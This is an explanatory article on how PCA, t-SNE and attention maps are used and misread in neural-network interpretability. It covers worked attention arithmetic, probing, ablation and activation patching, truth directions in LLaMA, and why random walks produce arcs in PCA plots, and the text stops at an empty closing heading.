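# What t-SNE, PCA and attention maps show about the inside of neural networks, and how they are misread

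## Activations, attention weights and how a claim about a network is tested

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Much of it begins with a researcher running a trained network on some inputs, recording the numbers its layers compute, and drawing them. Principal component analysis (PCA), t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) and UMAP, a newer relative of t-SNE, turn each long list of numbers into a dot on a page. An attention map shows, as a heat map or a set of lines, how strongly one part of a language model links each word to the others.

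In an early example from 1991, Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to a small recurrent network to follow its internal state from word to word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field). Attention maps became common after 2017 with the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Some closely resembled grammatical relations, linking a verb to its object or a pronoun to its noun. Researchers took such maps as explanations of what a model does, but this reading came into doubt when others changed the attention weights or switched off parts of the model (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*).

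### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one input, or for one word of it. This list is a vector, which one can treat as a point in a space with one axis per number. Three numbers give a point in ordinary three-dimensional space. Layers in language models produce hundreds or thousands of numbers, so nobody can see the points directly, although the distances and angles between them still have exact values.

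A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" takes four of them in one version of the Llama model, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which describes a browser tool for teaching these ideas to non-specialists. Each token starts with a vector from a lookup table. Every later block of the network computes an update and adds it to that vector. The running total for a token is its residual stream, and the habit of treating it as a shared channel that all the blocks read from and write to goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In symbols, with h₀ for the starting vector:

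activation after layer L = h₀ + the attention outputs of layers 1 to L + the feed-forward outputs of layers 1 to L

(The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block.)

Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens. In models that generate text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector h by a matrix W₁ to get a longer vector, adds a constant b₁, and applies a nonlinear function σ (the original transformer used one that sets negative numbers to zero). It then multiplies by a second matrix W₂ to return to the original length and adds a constant b₂. The result is W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. After the last layer, a final matrix turns each token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary,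 and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

### One attention head, with numbers

An attention block contains several heads, which run in parallel and do the same arithmetic with different matrices. Each head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens it can attend to.

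With the three tokens "the", "cat" and "sleeps", a head that updates "sleeps" might use the query (2, 0). It scores each token by taking the dot product of the query with that token's key, which means multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding the products. The head then divides each score by √2, the square root of the number of entries in the key, and applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by their total.

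| Source token | Key | Score | Score ÷ √2 | e to that power | Attention weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.045 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.768 | (0, 2) |
| sleeps | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.187 | (1, 1) |

The three weights add up to 1. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and sums the results, which gives (0.23, 1.72). The output matrix then turns this vector into an update with as many numbers as the residual stream. In this example, the stream has three numbers and the output matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), so the update is (0.23, 1.72, −1.49). If the residual stream for "sleeps" is (1, 0, 2), this head changes it to (1.23, 1.72, 0.51), before the other heads and the feed-forward block add their own updates.

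An attention map of this head is a three-by-three grid with the weights 0.045, 0.768 and 0.187 in its bottom row.

### What is missing before anyone draws a plot

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP start from a set of activation vectors taken from one place in the network. To collect them, a researcher chooses a layer and either takes one token per text or averages over tokens. The set leaves out the other layers and the matrices that later blocks apply to these vectors. Leaving out the matrices matters a good deal, because a later block may respond strongly to a direction in which the vectors hardly differ and may ignore one in which they differ a lot.

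The grid of attention weights also leaves out the value vectors and the output matrix. Changing the value vector of "cat" in the example from (0, 2) to (0, 0) doesn't change the grid, so a token can have a large weight and still contribute almost nothing to the head's output. The grid doesn't show the sizes of the scores either, since adding 100 to all three would give the same weights. Each grid covers only one head on one text. BERT, a widely studied model from 2018, has 144 heads in its standard version, so a single sentence yields 144 grids, and someone chooses which one to print.

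A path shows the running total after each layer for one token or one whole input. It leaves out the separate updates that make up that total, so if two attention heads in the same layer write opposite updates, the updates cancel and neither appears in the path.

### Present, arranged, used

People use these pictures to support three kinds of claim. The weakest is that an activation contains some information, so that one could work out from the vector whether, say, the sentence was in the past tense. Another is that the activations have a certain arrangement, such as clusters, a line or a ring. The strongest is that the network uses the information, so that its output would differ if the information were different or missing. Most disputes about PCA plots, t-SNE maps and attention maps are about which of these claims each can support, and most misreadings consist of taking evidence for one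 of the first two claims as evidence for the last.

A network small enough to check by hand shows that an activation can contain information the output does not use. Its activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if a film review is favourable and 0 if it is not; the second is 1 if the review is in the past tense and 0 otherwise. The output is three times the first number plus zero times the second. If we plot the activations for a thousand reviews, they form four tight clusters at the corners of a square. The plot separates the reviews by tense, and tense can be read off the second number without error, but it has no effect on the output because that number is multiplied by zero.

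Trained networks also carry information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a data set in which every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to tell past from present in other sentences. For one of the encoders, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When an encoder of the same design was trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense text, the probe's accuracy was 82.9 per cent.

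Much of that accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors the encoders started with. When the researchers began from random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to about 63 and 64 per cent, still above chance and still close together. They also ran a cleaner test with strings of letters. Two strings counted as matching if they began with the same letter, a or b, and the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it in the activations well above chance, though less well when the encoder was small. These experiments show that the task did not require the information, but not whether a given network's output depends on it anyway. Testing that requires interfering with the network.

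### Ablation and activation patching

An intervention changes an activation or a component during a run to see what happens to the output. The simplest kind is ablation, in which the researcher runs the network normally, runs it again on the same inputs with one component's output replaced, and compares how well it does each time. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which in the example would leave the stream for "sleeps" at (1, 0, 2). But zero is not a neutral value for the later layers, which may never have received a stream without the head's usual contribution. Mean ablation therefore replaces the head's output with its average over a data set. If that average were (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the stream would be (1.3, 0.2, 2.1). This keeps the head's average contribution and removes only what is specific to this sentence.

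Ablation can also remove a direction instead of a component. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, researchers take the direction along which a probe reads a property and subtract each activation's projection onto it. In the film-review network, this sets the second number to zero and leaves every output unchanged. In a large network, an unchanged output is weaker evidence that the property is unused, because the information may also be stored elsewhere.

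Ablation also doesn't show which information in an activation affected the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an activation for the prompt "The Colosseum is in" carries many facts, including that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. If the activation is destroyed, the answer may change because any of these facts is lost. Activation patching narrows the test by replacing the activation with one from a second, closely matched prompt. Lincroft and colleagues give the following standard example.

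1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the source) and "The Colosseum is in" (the target).
2. Run the source prompt, which the model completes with "Paris", and save its activations.
3. Run the target prompt and record its output, "Rome".
4. Run the target prompt again, but at one layer and one token overwrite the activation with the saved one.
5. Measure how far the output has moved. A usual measure is the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". If this margin is 4 in the ordinary run and −2 after the patch, the effect is 6.
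6. Repeat for other layers, tokens or components.

Patching locates different things depending on the second prompt. If the source is an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, patching locates where the model represents the language. If one prompt has "in the country of" where the other has "in the city of", it locates what determines whether the model names the country or the city.

The result also depends on the direction of the copy. The clean prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit that the two tests can give different answers. If component C produces the right output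 only when A and B are both right, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, so the first test misses A. Corrupting A alone breaks the output, so the second test detects it. If either A or B is enough, the first test detects A and the second misses it.

A positive result of this kind is direct evidence that the network uses the patched activations, which no plot of recorded activations can give. But it is evidence only about the difference between the two prompts, not about inputs unlike them. Experiments in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) showed that the choice of measure and corrupted prompt can also change the result.

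### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must test the two separately, and that human judgement can test only plausibility. They reason that someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

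They illustrate the danger with an invented system that draws a heat map over the words of a text. The map highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon perform better with the map because the sensible-looking maps accompany right answers. The map would therefore pass a test that measured only user performance, even though it misrepresents which words mattered to the model's answer.

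Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of an input matter more than others. Erasing the words that the map ranks highest should change the output, and erasing the lowest-ranked words should not. This test assumes that words contribute independently of one another, which they often do not, and Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse the assumption. They also expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness, measured for a particular model, task or group of inputs, rather than a verdict on a whole method. That standard seems right for pictures too, which discard more than most explanations do.

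Observations and interventions can also both be checked with a null comparison, which repeats the same plot or measurement on data known to lack the claimed structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found with the standard analyses of the time that parts of its brain appeared to respond. The paper collects similar cases from interpretability, in which probes and even causal analyses give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

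The choice of null depends on the claim. If the claim is that training produced some clusters, a fair comparison is the same plot for an untrained copy of the network, because an untrained network still preserves much of the structure in its inputs. If the claim is that a probe has found tense, one can retrain the probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. For an ablation, Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with removing randomly chosen components of the same total size, since removing enough of any network will damage its output.

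## Principal component analysis and what variance leaves out

Principal component analysis (PCA), which dates from 1901, finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. A PCA plot shows where each activation lies along the first two of these directions.

### From activations to a plot

Suppose a researcher has recorded n activations h₁, …, hₙ at one layer, each a vector of d numbers. PCA then takes four steps.

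1. Centre the activations. Average them to get a mean vector m, and subtract it from each one, so that xᵢ = hᵢ − m.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/n)(x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ), a table with d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. The entry in row j and column k measures how far coordinates j and k rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions u that C stretches without turning, so that Cu = λu. The number λ equals the variance of the activations along u. Sorted from the largest λ to the smallest, these directions are the principal components, and they all stand at right angles to one another.
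4. Project. Activation i becomes a dot with the coordinates u₁·xᵢ and u₂·xᵢ.

The explained variance of a component is its λ divided by the sum of all of them.

No other plane lies closer to the activations, if closeness means the average squared distance from a point to the plane. That average is the sum of the λs left out. Projection also never lengthens a distance, because for any two activations

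(true distance)² = (distance in the plot)² + (distance at right angles to the plane)²

A gap between two groups in the plot is therefore at least as wide in the full space. But two dots in the same place on the plot may be far apart in the d − 2 dimensions it omits.

### A feature with 1 per cent of the variance

An activation might consist of two independent numbers. The first has variance 100 and no effect on the output. The second is +1 or −1 equally often, so its variance is 1, and the network outputs "yes" when it is positive and "no" when it is negative. The first principal component lies along the axis of the first number and explains 100/101, or 99 per cent, of the variance. A plot along that component contains no information about the output.

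With only two numbers, a two-dimensional plot would still show the feature, but real activations have far more. If we add a third number that is also irrelevant to the output and has variance 4, the two leading components hold 104/105 of the variance, again 99 per cent, and the usual plot no longer shows the feature. The activations (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0) fall on the same dot, although the network produces opposite outputs for them.

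The ranking can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Suppose we multiply the feature by 20 and divide the weight applied to it by 20. The network's answers don't change, but the feature's variance is now 400 and it becomes the first component, with 79 per cent of the total variance. Variance depends on the scale at which a network stores something, and the next layer's weights can undo that scale.

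Some researchers nevertheless use explained variance as a score for interpretability. In *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) compare training objectives and treat a larger share of variance in the top two components as a sign of more structured features. Their objectives pull each input's activation towards a central point for its class, so a high share may well reflect tight classes, but greater nuisance variation would also raise the score.

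### True and false statements

PCA does better when the researcher controls what varies. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether LLaMA-2 language models represent the truth of a statement along a single direction. They wrote sets of simple statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so that little varied within a set except the names and the truth value.

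Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide which activations to plot. They had the model label the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" true or false, and copied in activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Some of the activations that affected the answer were at the end of the statement, over its last word and the full stop. They then plotted the activations at the full stop. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements separated clearly along the top two principal components. Over the last word, the leading components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that every sentence ending in "China" appeared together whether it was true or not.

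The plots also showed that the direction separating true from false statements could vary between sets of statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions, so the true statements of one set lay on the same side as the false statements of the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two sets lined up. A direction for "these two things go together" would explain this kind of reversal, because it would point toward the true statements when they are plain and toward the false ones when they are negated.

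To test whether the models used such a direction, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the mean activation of the false statements from the mean of the true ones. They added this vector to the activations at the end of false statements, subtracted it for true ones, and measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The score is the fraction of the gap between true and false statements that the intervention closes. For example, if the difference in probability averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and adding the vector raises the false ones to 0.42, the score is 1.02/1.2, or 0.85. Marks and Tegmark took their directions from one kind of text and tested them on another, statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

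| Text that supplied the direction | How they found it | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely non-factual text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

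The first row is strong evidence that the models use something close to truth when they label these statements. The logistic regression probe classified the Spanish statements about as accurately, but its direction had much less effect in the smaller model, so a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to its direction's influence on the output. The scores in the last row are high for a control, perhaps because truth and probability are closely correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements. But probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability diverge, so plausibility cannot fully explain the results. None of these directions was a principal component. The interventions supported the claim that the plots had suggested, but did not show whether the plotted axes themselves affect the output.

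Later work has narrowed the claim. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that, across many tasks, a probe trained on one generally fails on another and the probes' directions are close to perpendicular, though some pairs of tasks overlap and transfer better. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that transfer also depends on the wording of the prompt. Probes there are scored by the chance that they rank a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the prompt gave no instruction, a probe trained on one arithmetic task scored 0.96 on factual recall, while a probe trained on another arithmetic task transferred only weakly. With an instruction to judge truth, the two probes scored 1.0 and 0.96, but transfer to harder tasks still failed.

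A truth direction could plausibly form because it helps a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so telling them apart helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a line. This result fits better with a direction that holds within familiar kinds of text than with a universal one.

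### Large values and long vectors

A few very large values can dominate a PCA plot. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are on a far larger scale than the others, and a massive activation is a single enormous value at a particular token. A coordinate that equals 1,000 at every token has no effect, because centring removes it. But suppose a set has 1,000 activations with 100 coordinates, each of variance 1, and one activation has an extra 1,000 in one coordinate. That value adds 999 to a total variance of 100, so the first component accounts for about 91 per cent of the variance and mainly separates that activation from the other 999. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before PCA reduces this effect, but it also inflates coordinates that hardly vary.

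The length of the activation vectors can dominate PCA in the same way. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3, a small language model from Google, 85 statements that were coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or unsettled, and recorded the activation just before the model began its answer. At layer 12 the top two components explained 94.3 per cent of the variance, but the first, which explained 92.2 per cent, almost exactly tracked the length of the activation vector (correlation 0.99995). When Lee rescaled every vector to length one and reran PCA, the first component explained 26.1 per cent.

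This check takes a few lines of code, and it matters especially in transformers. The normalisation step before each block rescales the vector, so the next block receives little of the difference in length that fills such a plot. (Length still has some effect further on, since an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.)

The four kinds of statement did not form four clusters at any depth Lee plotted. A linear probe nevertheless distinguished coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.79 at layer 18. Chance is 0.5, and a classifier given only the number of tokens reached 0.54. The sample is small, and all the coherent statements were controls written for the purpose, so the probe may have detected something about how they were written, but even then it found a difference that the plots did not show.

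### Features the network uses but the plot omits

The worked example has a close counterpart in a trained network. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small feed-forward network to report two facts about a string of 32 ones and zeros. The easy fact was the value of a single position, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other positions was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly, even for new strings, and read both from the same layer in the same way.

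Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5 per cent. A plot of the top two components shows two clean clusters, sorted entirely by the easy feature. Anyone who saw only this plot would conclude that the network was doing something very simple. When the researchers kept only those two components of the activation, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four.

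They also confirmed by intervention that the network used both features. Adding a vector along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard answers and left the easy ones unchanged, and adding one along the easy feature's direction did the reverse. Flipping the hard answers took a smaller vector, which makes sense because the hard feature's two values lie closer together. If variance measured importance, one would expect the opposite.

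The imbalance arises partly because the network learns the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's variance keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but didn't eliminate it. The network can also compute a complicated feature in several ways, which produce different activation patterns and spread the feature's variance over more directions. As more easy features were added, the hard one moved to later and later components. t-SNE plots showed the hard feature somewhat better at first, but they too stopped showing it once there were enough easy features.

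PCA favours simple features in some networks but not in others, which makes its bias harder to correct for. When Lampinen and colleagues trained image classifiers to report colour, texture and shape, colour, the easiest feature, accounted for the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks. In ResNets, which add each layer's output to a running total much as transformers do, shape, the hardest, accounted for the most. In transformers, features with more possible answers tended to take more variance near the output. The researchers also mention work on a network trained on photographs in which simpler features mattered more to its decisions. Variance may therefore sometimes track importance, but only intervening on the network can show when it does.

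A test on familiar data may not reveal the loss. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, which requires remembering which bracket is still open. They replaced the second layer's keys and queries with their projections onto a few leading directions, found by singular value decomposition, the matrix factorisation behind PCA. With four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100 per cent of the time on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the simplified model often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect.

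The low-dimensional picture was still informative. One of its axes separated odd nesting depths from even ones. When the model made a mistake at shallow depths, its attention tended to land two levels too high or too low, as it would if the model confused depths of the same parity. The missing directions held the finer distinctions that the model needed for unfamiliar cases.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference. The gap was largest for a head that helped to copy a word from earlier in the program. With 16 of the head's 64 dimensions left, predictions of repeated words agreed with the original's 75 per cent of the time on Java and as little as 61 per cent on new languages. These were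 small models, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Even so, reproducing a network's behaviour on the data used to build the summary is an easier test than reproducing it on new data.

### Naming a component

After plotting the activations, researchers usually interpret an axis by reading the texts at its far ends and looking for something they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this method can suggest a different meaning for each dataset. In questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia they were historical sentences that began with a date, and in novels they described characters taking things out of bags and pockets.

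Each neuron had an average of 2.5 apparent meanings across four collections of text. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80 per cent of the neurons, but they also found one for 82 per cent of randomly chosen directions. For randomly drawn sets of sentences, the figure was 14 per cent. A clear theme at the end of an axis is therefore weak evidence that the axis is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to BERT placing similar sentences near one another, so that the extreme points in almost any direction are neighbours with something in common. They also attribute it partly to each collection filling its own region of the space. However, they did find some directions along which the same words became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections.

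Their experiments did not cover principal components, which have the further weakness that PCA computes new axes whenever the data change, while a neuron stays the same. The minimum precaution is to compute the axis on one data set and interpret it using the examples that fall at its extremes in another.

Barez and colleagues summarise benchmarks from 2025 that tested PCA directions on practical tasks. PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting whether a text contained a given concept and at steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary, were among the methods that beat it. At localisation, which means finding where a model holds a particular variable, PCA sometimes beat sparse autoencoders but generally did worse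 than simple methods that use labelled examples.

PCA doesn't use labels, so it is unsurprising that it loses to methods that do. Its losses to sparse autoencoders, which don't use labels either, are more informative. Barez and colleagues suggest that much of the information of interest depends on context and doesn't show up in overall variance, and that the features a network uses may overlap, while principal components must be at right angles to each other. They still recommend PCA as a baseline because it is fast and stable.

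### Looking from more than one side

A plot of the first two components is one of many possible views of a space, and sometimes there is little reason to prefer it. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020) gives the example of a handwritten digit classifier whose final layer has ten numbers, its confidence in each digit. If the digits are equally common, the activations vary about equally in many directions, and the third component captures nearly as much variance as either of the first two.

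The Grand Tour replaces the single plot with an animation. It rotates the activations smoothly and at random in the full space and projects them onto the screen at each moment, so a viewer who watches long enough sees something close to every possible two-dimensional view. Because each frame is a linear projection, an activation halfway between two others stays halfway between them on the screen. A viewer can also keep the projection fixed and watch the activations move as the network trains. In a suitable view of the digit classifier, the 1s move to their corner at the fourteenth pass through the training data and the 7s at the twenty-first.

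A viewer can also choose the projection by dragging the ten axes. For a clothing classifier, this produced a triangle with sandals, sneakers and ankle boots at its corners. Most of the uncertain images lay along the edges, where the network was uncertain between two kinds of shoe. For pullovers, coats and shirts, the middle of the triangle filled up as well, because the network was uncertain among all three for some images.

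The method works well in ten dimensions. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, a random one-dimensional view shows the feature more strongly than the nuisance only if it lies within about 6 degrees of the feature's axis, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. With thousands of coordinates that all vary, such views are so rare that a viewer is unlikely to see one by waiting.

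## Curves and loops that principal component analysis produces from ordered data

Researchers often apply PCA to ordered points, such as a network's weights after each training step, one token's activation after each layer, or the activations at successive positions in a text. The plots tend to show a smooth arc or a loop. A series of purely random steps produces the same arc, so the arc alone does not show that one process grows steadily while another rises and falls back.

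### Why a random walk looks like an arc

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, building on an earlier analysis of influenza evolution. The walk starts at zero and adds a random step each time:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

The steps are independent, with mean zero and an average squared length of 1. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of perpendicular steps add up, so

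(distance from xₛ to xₜ)² ≈ |t − s|

Chance therefore has almost no effect on the distances between points on the walk. It changes only the walk's orientation, which doesn't affect the PCA plot because PCA fits its axes to the data.

The distances also explain the bend. After 1,000 steps, the end is √1000, or 31.6, from the start, and the midpoint is √500, or 22.4, from each. If the path were straight, the midpoint would be 15.8 from each. So the start, midpoint and end form a triangle with a right angle at the midpoint.

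The exact curve comes from the table of inner products between positions, whose eigenvectors (after centring) give the coordinates of the dots.

1. The inner product of xₛ and xₜ is about min(s, t), the number of steps the two positions share.
2. The inverse of this table has 2 on the diagonal, −1 beside it and 0 elsewhere, apart from a 1 in the last corner. Away from the ends, it turns a sequence f into 2fₜ − fₜ₋₁ − fₜ₊₁.
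3. If fₜ = cos(πkt/n), where n is the number of steps, the result is 2[1 − cos(πk/n)] fₜ. The cosine comes back multiplied by a constant, so it is an eigenvector. (Sines also satisfy this equation, but centring and the ends of the walk leave only the cosines.)
4. The original table has the inverse of that constant as its eigenvalue. For a long walk this is about n²/(π²k²).
5. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so component k has a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

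Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein give the total variance as n(n+1)/2, which is the value before centring. The centred total is about n²/6, but their formula for each component's share of the variance is still right because they require the shares to add up to 1.

The table gives the first three components, scaled so that the first runs from 1 to −1.

| Component | Share of variance | Start | Quarter | Half | Three quarters | End |
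|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.33 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.33 |

The first component, cos θ, changes steadily from start to end, while the second, cos 2θ, falls and then returns. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The second and third components form a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop. Both are Lissajous curves, the figures a point traces when its horizontal and vertical coordinates oscillate at different frequencies.

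The first two components hold 76 per cent of the variance, which the paper rounds to about 80, and the first twelve hold 95 per cent. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, each component's share of the variance closely matched the formula. Plotted along each of the first five components, the walk generally differed from the predicted cosine by less than the width of the line. The steps don't have to be normally distributed or equally large in every direction, as long as they spread over many more directions than there are steps.

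The arc appears well before that limit. The forum post *the purposeful drunkard* shows random walks of increasing dimension projected onto their top two principal components. A five-dimensional walk looks like a scribble. With 250 points in 25 dimensions, the arc begins to show, and by 500 dimensions the walk appears to move steadily from one side of the plot to the other.

### Plots of training runs

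In a PCA plot of training, each point represents all of a network's weights after one training step. Li and colleagues noted in 2018 that most of the variance in such plots lies in the first two components. This doesn't show that training happens mostly within a plane, because a random walk that takes a new direction at every step also has 76 per cent of its variance in two components.

Training isn't a free random walk, of course, since the gradient pulls the weights towards lower error. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein therefore added a quadratic bowl, in which each step starts with a pull towards the bottom:

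xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

At first the pull is weak and the walk behaves as before. At a distance of 1/√(α(2 − α)) from the bottom, the pull balances the random steps. With α = 0.01 this distance is about 7 step lengths, which the walk reaches after roughly 50 steps. In a space with very many dimensions, it then wanders around a sphere of that radius and never returns to the bottom. In runs of 1,000 steps, the plots were almost identical to those of a free walk when α was 0.0001, began to differ visibly at 0.001, and were unrecognisable at 0.1.

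A real bowl is steeper in some directions than in others. The walk spreads furthest in the flattest directions, where the gradient has the least effect and the motion is most like a free random walk. These directions account for most of the variance, so PCA mainly shows this part of the motion.

The researchers then compared these processes with a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and with ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights trained on the much larger ImageNet set. PCA on all of ResNet-50's weights was infeasible, so they first projected the weights at random into 30,000 dimensions. The linear model's variances came to resemble those of a walk in a bowl. ResNet-50's resembled those of a random walk with a strong drift, meaning a constant push in one direction. In the middle of training, ResNet-50's plots looked almost identical to those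 of a random walk, apart from extra variance along the first component.

ResNet-50 classified about 71 per cent of the validation images correctly, so it had learned something even though its training path formed an arc like a random walk's. This kind of plot can therefore look much the same whether or not a network has learned anything. The ways the path differs from a random walk are more informative. The large first component and the slight outward turn at the ends of the parabola suggest that the weights kept moving in a consistent direction for long stretches.

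A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* warns against dismissing the curves altogether. The commenter argues that when a process develops in stages, the turning point of the second component tends to fall at the midpoint of development, even if that midpoint comes early or late in clock time. The commenter had seen this in a few systems but had only part of a proof. A turning point may therefore be a good place to look for a change, though another measurement would need to confirm it.

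### The same shapes in votes, genes and neurons

The effect doesn't require a random walk. It appears wherever neighbours in some order are similar and the similarity fades with distance.

Statisticians call the arc a horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, found one in the 2005 roll-call votes of the US House of Representatives. They used classical multidimensional scaling, which places points so that their distances match a given table and gives the same picture as PCA when those are straight-line distances. They showed that horseshoes arise when an exponential function reduces the influence of large distances. If legislators are spread along a political line but the measured distance levels off for legislators who are far apart, the two ends measure as barely further from each other than from the middle, so the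 line has to bend.

The mistake affected population genetics, where Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues interpreted smooth gradients in PCA maps of European genes as the result of ancient human expansions. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts how Novembre and Stephens later showed that similar gradients can arise without any expansion, when people tend to have children with others who live nearby. Expansions can also produce gradients, but in simulations of farmers spreading across Europe, these often ran at right angles to the direction of travel. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation in Population Genetic Data*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) responded by building the expected similarity between neighbouring places into the PCA model.

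Neuroscientists have met the same problem as phantom oscillations, a name from a 2023 paper by Shinn. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on that paper, explain that signals which are smooth, or which are shifted copies of one another, give oscillating components even if nothing in the brain oscillates. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how the shifts do this. Suppose every neuron gives the same bell-shaped response z(t), with its own strength aᵢ and a small shift in time τᵢ. Then

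response of neuron i ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The first component looks like the bell and the second like its slope, which rises above zero and then dips below it.

### Positions and layers in GPT-2 and LLaMA

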